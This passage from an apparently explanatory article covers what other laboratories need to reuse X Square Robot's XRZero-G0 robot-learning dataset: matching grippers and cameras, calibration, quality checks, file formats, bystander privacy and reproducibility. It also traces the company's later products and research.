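Success at sorting the parts rose from 10% to 65%. If the two policies were equally good, a difference this large would occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tests. The improvement with socks could easily be chance, and the policy already succeeded 80% of the time, which left little room to improve.

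After pre-training on the extra recordings alone, the model could barely do the tasks, so it still needed training on them. Ohkawa and colleagues attribute this to the wide range of movements in the collection. The pre-trained policy also had more training in total, which may explain part of its gain, and the same may be true of XRZero-G0's 1:1 mix.

The YUBI subset was about four times as large as G0-Dataset, but a measurement in *HiFi-UMI* suggests that 2,000 hours could also be useful. As Simple AI's researchers added pre-training data, the model's error in predicting movements on new tasks fell approximately as

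error ∝ D^(−0.268)

where D is the amount of data. Halving D from 4,000 hours to 2,000 therefore raises the error by a factor of 2^0.268, or about 20%. Most of the benefit of 4,000 hours should remain if the smaller collection is just as varied and accurate. X Square Robot could test this by repeating the YUBI comparison with its own dataset.

### What another laboratory needs in order to use the data

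A robot needs a gripper like the one in the recordings. The policy learns to close the jaws when the object looks close enough in the wrist camera's image, and the right moment depends on the length and shape of the fingers. A robot with fingers 2 centimetres shorter might close them before they reach the object. Simple AI and X Square Robot both avoided this problem by using matching grippers.

For outsiders, this depends on whether they can build or buy the gripper. Ohkawa and colleagues published a design with 3D-printed parts that costs less than $200 per gripper, not counting the tracking system, and mounted it on three makes of robot. Users of G0-Dataset would need the designs of both the H-shaped and G-shaped grippers, a label on each recording showing which one the operator held, and data on how far the jaws were open.

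The cameras need to match too. Suppose a laboratory mounts its wrist camera one centimetre to the side of where it was during recording. With a focal length of 600 pixels, the object's position in the picture shifts by

600 × 1 cm / distance

or 40 pixels when the object is 15 centimetres away. The same error in the head camera's position shifts an object 60 centimetres away by only 10 pixels. A laboratory therefore needs the exact position of the wrist cameras and details of their lenses, which Wang and colleagues don't give in their paper.

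xdof's *ABC-130k*, a large real-robot collection, is a good model for this kind of documentation. Its two-armed robots have one camera above and one on each wrist, similar to XRZero-G0's three views. Its dataset page lists the arm and camera models, the picture resolutions and the video formats.

Calibration is needed to combine recordings from different sessions. A headset usually sets up new coordinates for each session, so the same numbers can refer to different places on two tables. To correct for this, Ohkawa and colleagues put a printed calibration board in the same position on every desk and filmed it with the desk and wrist cameras. If B stands for the board, W for the headset's room coordinates and G for the gripper, the gripper's pose relative to the board is

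T_BG = T_BW · T_WG

The calibration supplies T_BW, and the headset supplies T_WG. A policy that predicts relative movements mostly doesn't need this step, but a laboratory needs the recorded poses relative to the table to check whether its own robot can reach them.

The original controller poses and the transform from the controller to the gripper's tip would also help. If X Square Robot's measurement of that transform turned out to be off by one degree, users could correct every affected recording. With only the finished paths, they would have to work backwards from files that may already have lost frames to filtering.

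Users can run some quality checks themselves. Ohkawa and colleagues remove episodes that are too short, have frozen sensor readings, or contain physically implausible jumps between frames. They also reject any episode in which a gripper appears to rotate more than 90 degrees in a single frame. These checks need only the recorded paths, so users could run them on G0-Dataset, but they would also need the video to detect errors that look like normal movement.

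How much work this takes depends heavily on the file format, because robot datasets often store pictures, poses and labels in different ways, and each arrangement requires its own software. LeRobot is a shared format with tools for loading and training. According to Hugging Face, datasets in the format's third version load with one line of code and can be streamed from its site without first being downloaded in full.

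### Privacy of people in the recordings

Besides the task, a head camera used in a home can capture family members, photographs, letters and computer screens. Sound recordings can also include voices and conversations. People who agreed to wear the rig may understand this, but a visitor may not know they are being recorded.

Simple AI masked all the faces in HiFi-UMI-2K before releasing it, and *HiFi-UMI* discourages using the data for surveillance or identity tracking. Masking faces still leaves other identifying details, such as a name on an envelope or a distinctive tattoo. Leaving out the head video would reduce the risk further. Simple AI's policies don't use that video, but XRZero-G0's do, so removing it from G0-Dataset would take away one of the system's main features.

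X Square Robot doesn't mention face masking or bystander consent in its announcement. Laboratories that download the data may have to delete recordings later if someone in them objects. Deleting them is much easier if every episode has a permanent identifier and the publisher keeps a record of changes.

### From an open-source rig to a product line

X Square Robot named its July 2026 line of data-collection products QUANXTA Zero. The VR rig, now called Zero-G0, became one of the line's three devices. The flagship, Zero-G1, has neither the headset nor the backpack.

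The change suggests that X Square Robot saw the original rig's weight and bulk as a problem for commercial use, which fits the paper's plan for lighter electronics. It also means that a laboratory building the open-source rig won't have the company's newest design. Recordings from the two devices may differ in head-camera position and tracking errors, so anyone who combines them should label each episode with the device that produced it.

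X Square Robot reportedly filed a confidential application in August to list its shares in Hong Kong. A confidential filing keeps the draft prospectus private for now, but a public version could eventually show how much the company earns from data equipment. The company launched a developer platform in September.

X Square Robot's research has moved toward more complex hands. On 2 September, the company presented TwinDEX, a pair of matching three-fingered devices with nine independent movements each. A person wears one to record data and the robot uses the other. This keeps XRZero-G0's principle of matching the recording tool to the robot's hand, but it makes the older recordings less useful. G0-Dataset describes the hand's shape with one number, how far the two-jawed gripper is open, while TwinDEX needs nine.

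In August, X Square Robot presented HOST, a method that it says lets robots learn a new skill in seconds from one human video, without further training. The short description includes no success rates. If HOST works on tasks as difficult as arranging flowers, it may make hundreds of recordings per task unnecessary, although the underlying model would still need broad training data.

### Use by other researchers

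Later research refers to XRZero-G0, but the two most closely related projects of 2026 trained on their own recordings instead of its data. Simple AI's *HiFi-UMI* compares its hardware with XRZero-G0's. Ohkawa and colleagues cite XRZero-G0 among recent large handheld collections but leave it out of their table of comparable datasets. It is unconfirmed whether anyone outside X Square Robot has trained a policy on G0-Dataset or repeated the company's experiments.

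A published policy with test results would be much better evidence on this question than download counts, which can't settle it. Claru lists 35,000 downloads for HiFi-UMI-2K, but one laboratory can download a dataset many times, and many people never use the data they download.

To repeat the 10:1 experiment, an outside group would need the human recordings, the 500 teleoperated episodes, the selection of 50 used in the mixture, the training settings and access to a similar robot. X Square Robot doesn't list teleoperated episodes in its release. A laboratory could record its own on another robot, but if its result differed, the cause might be the robot or the new episodes.

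Testing the dataset for general training would be easier. A group could pre-train an open model on XRZero-G0-3K, teach it a few tasks on its own robot, and compare it with the same model without that pre-training.

Simulation might reduce the amount of real-robot testing such comparisons need. In October, X Square Robot presented X2Real, a set of 44 simulated tasks for testing robot policies. Across its tests, simulated and real results had a correlation of 0.84, which means a linear fit to the simulated results accounts for about 71% of the variation in the real ones. That is accurate enough to screen out weak policies, but two policies with similar scores would still need testing on a real robot. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee correct success rates, since adding 20 percentage points to every simulated score would leave the correlation unchanged.
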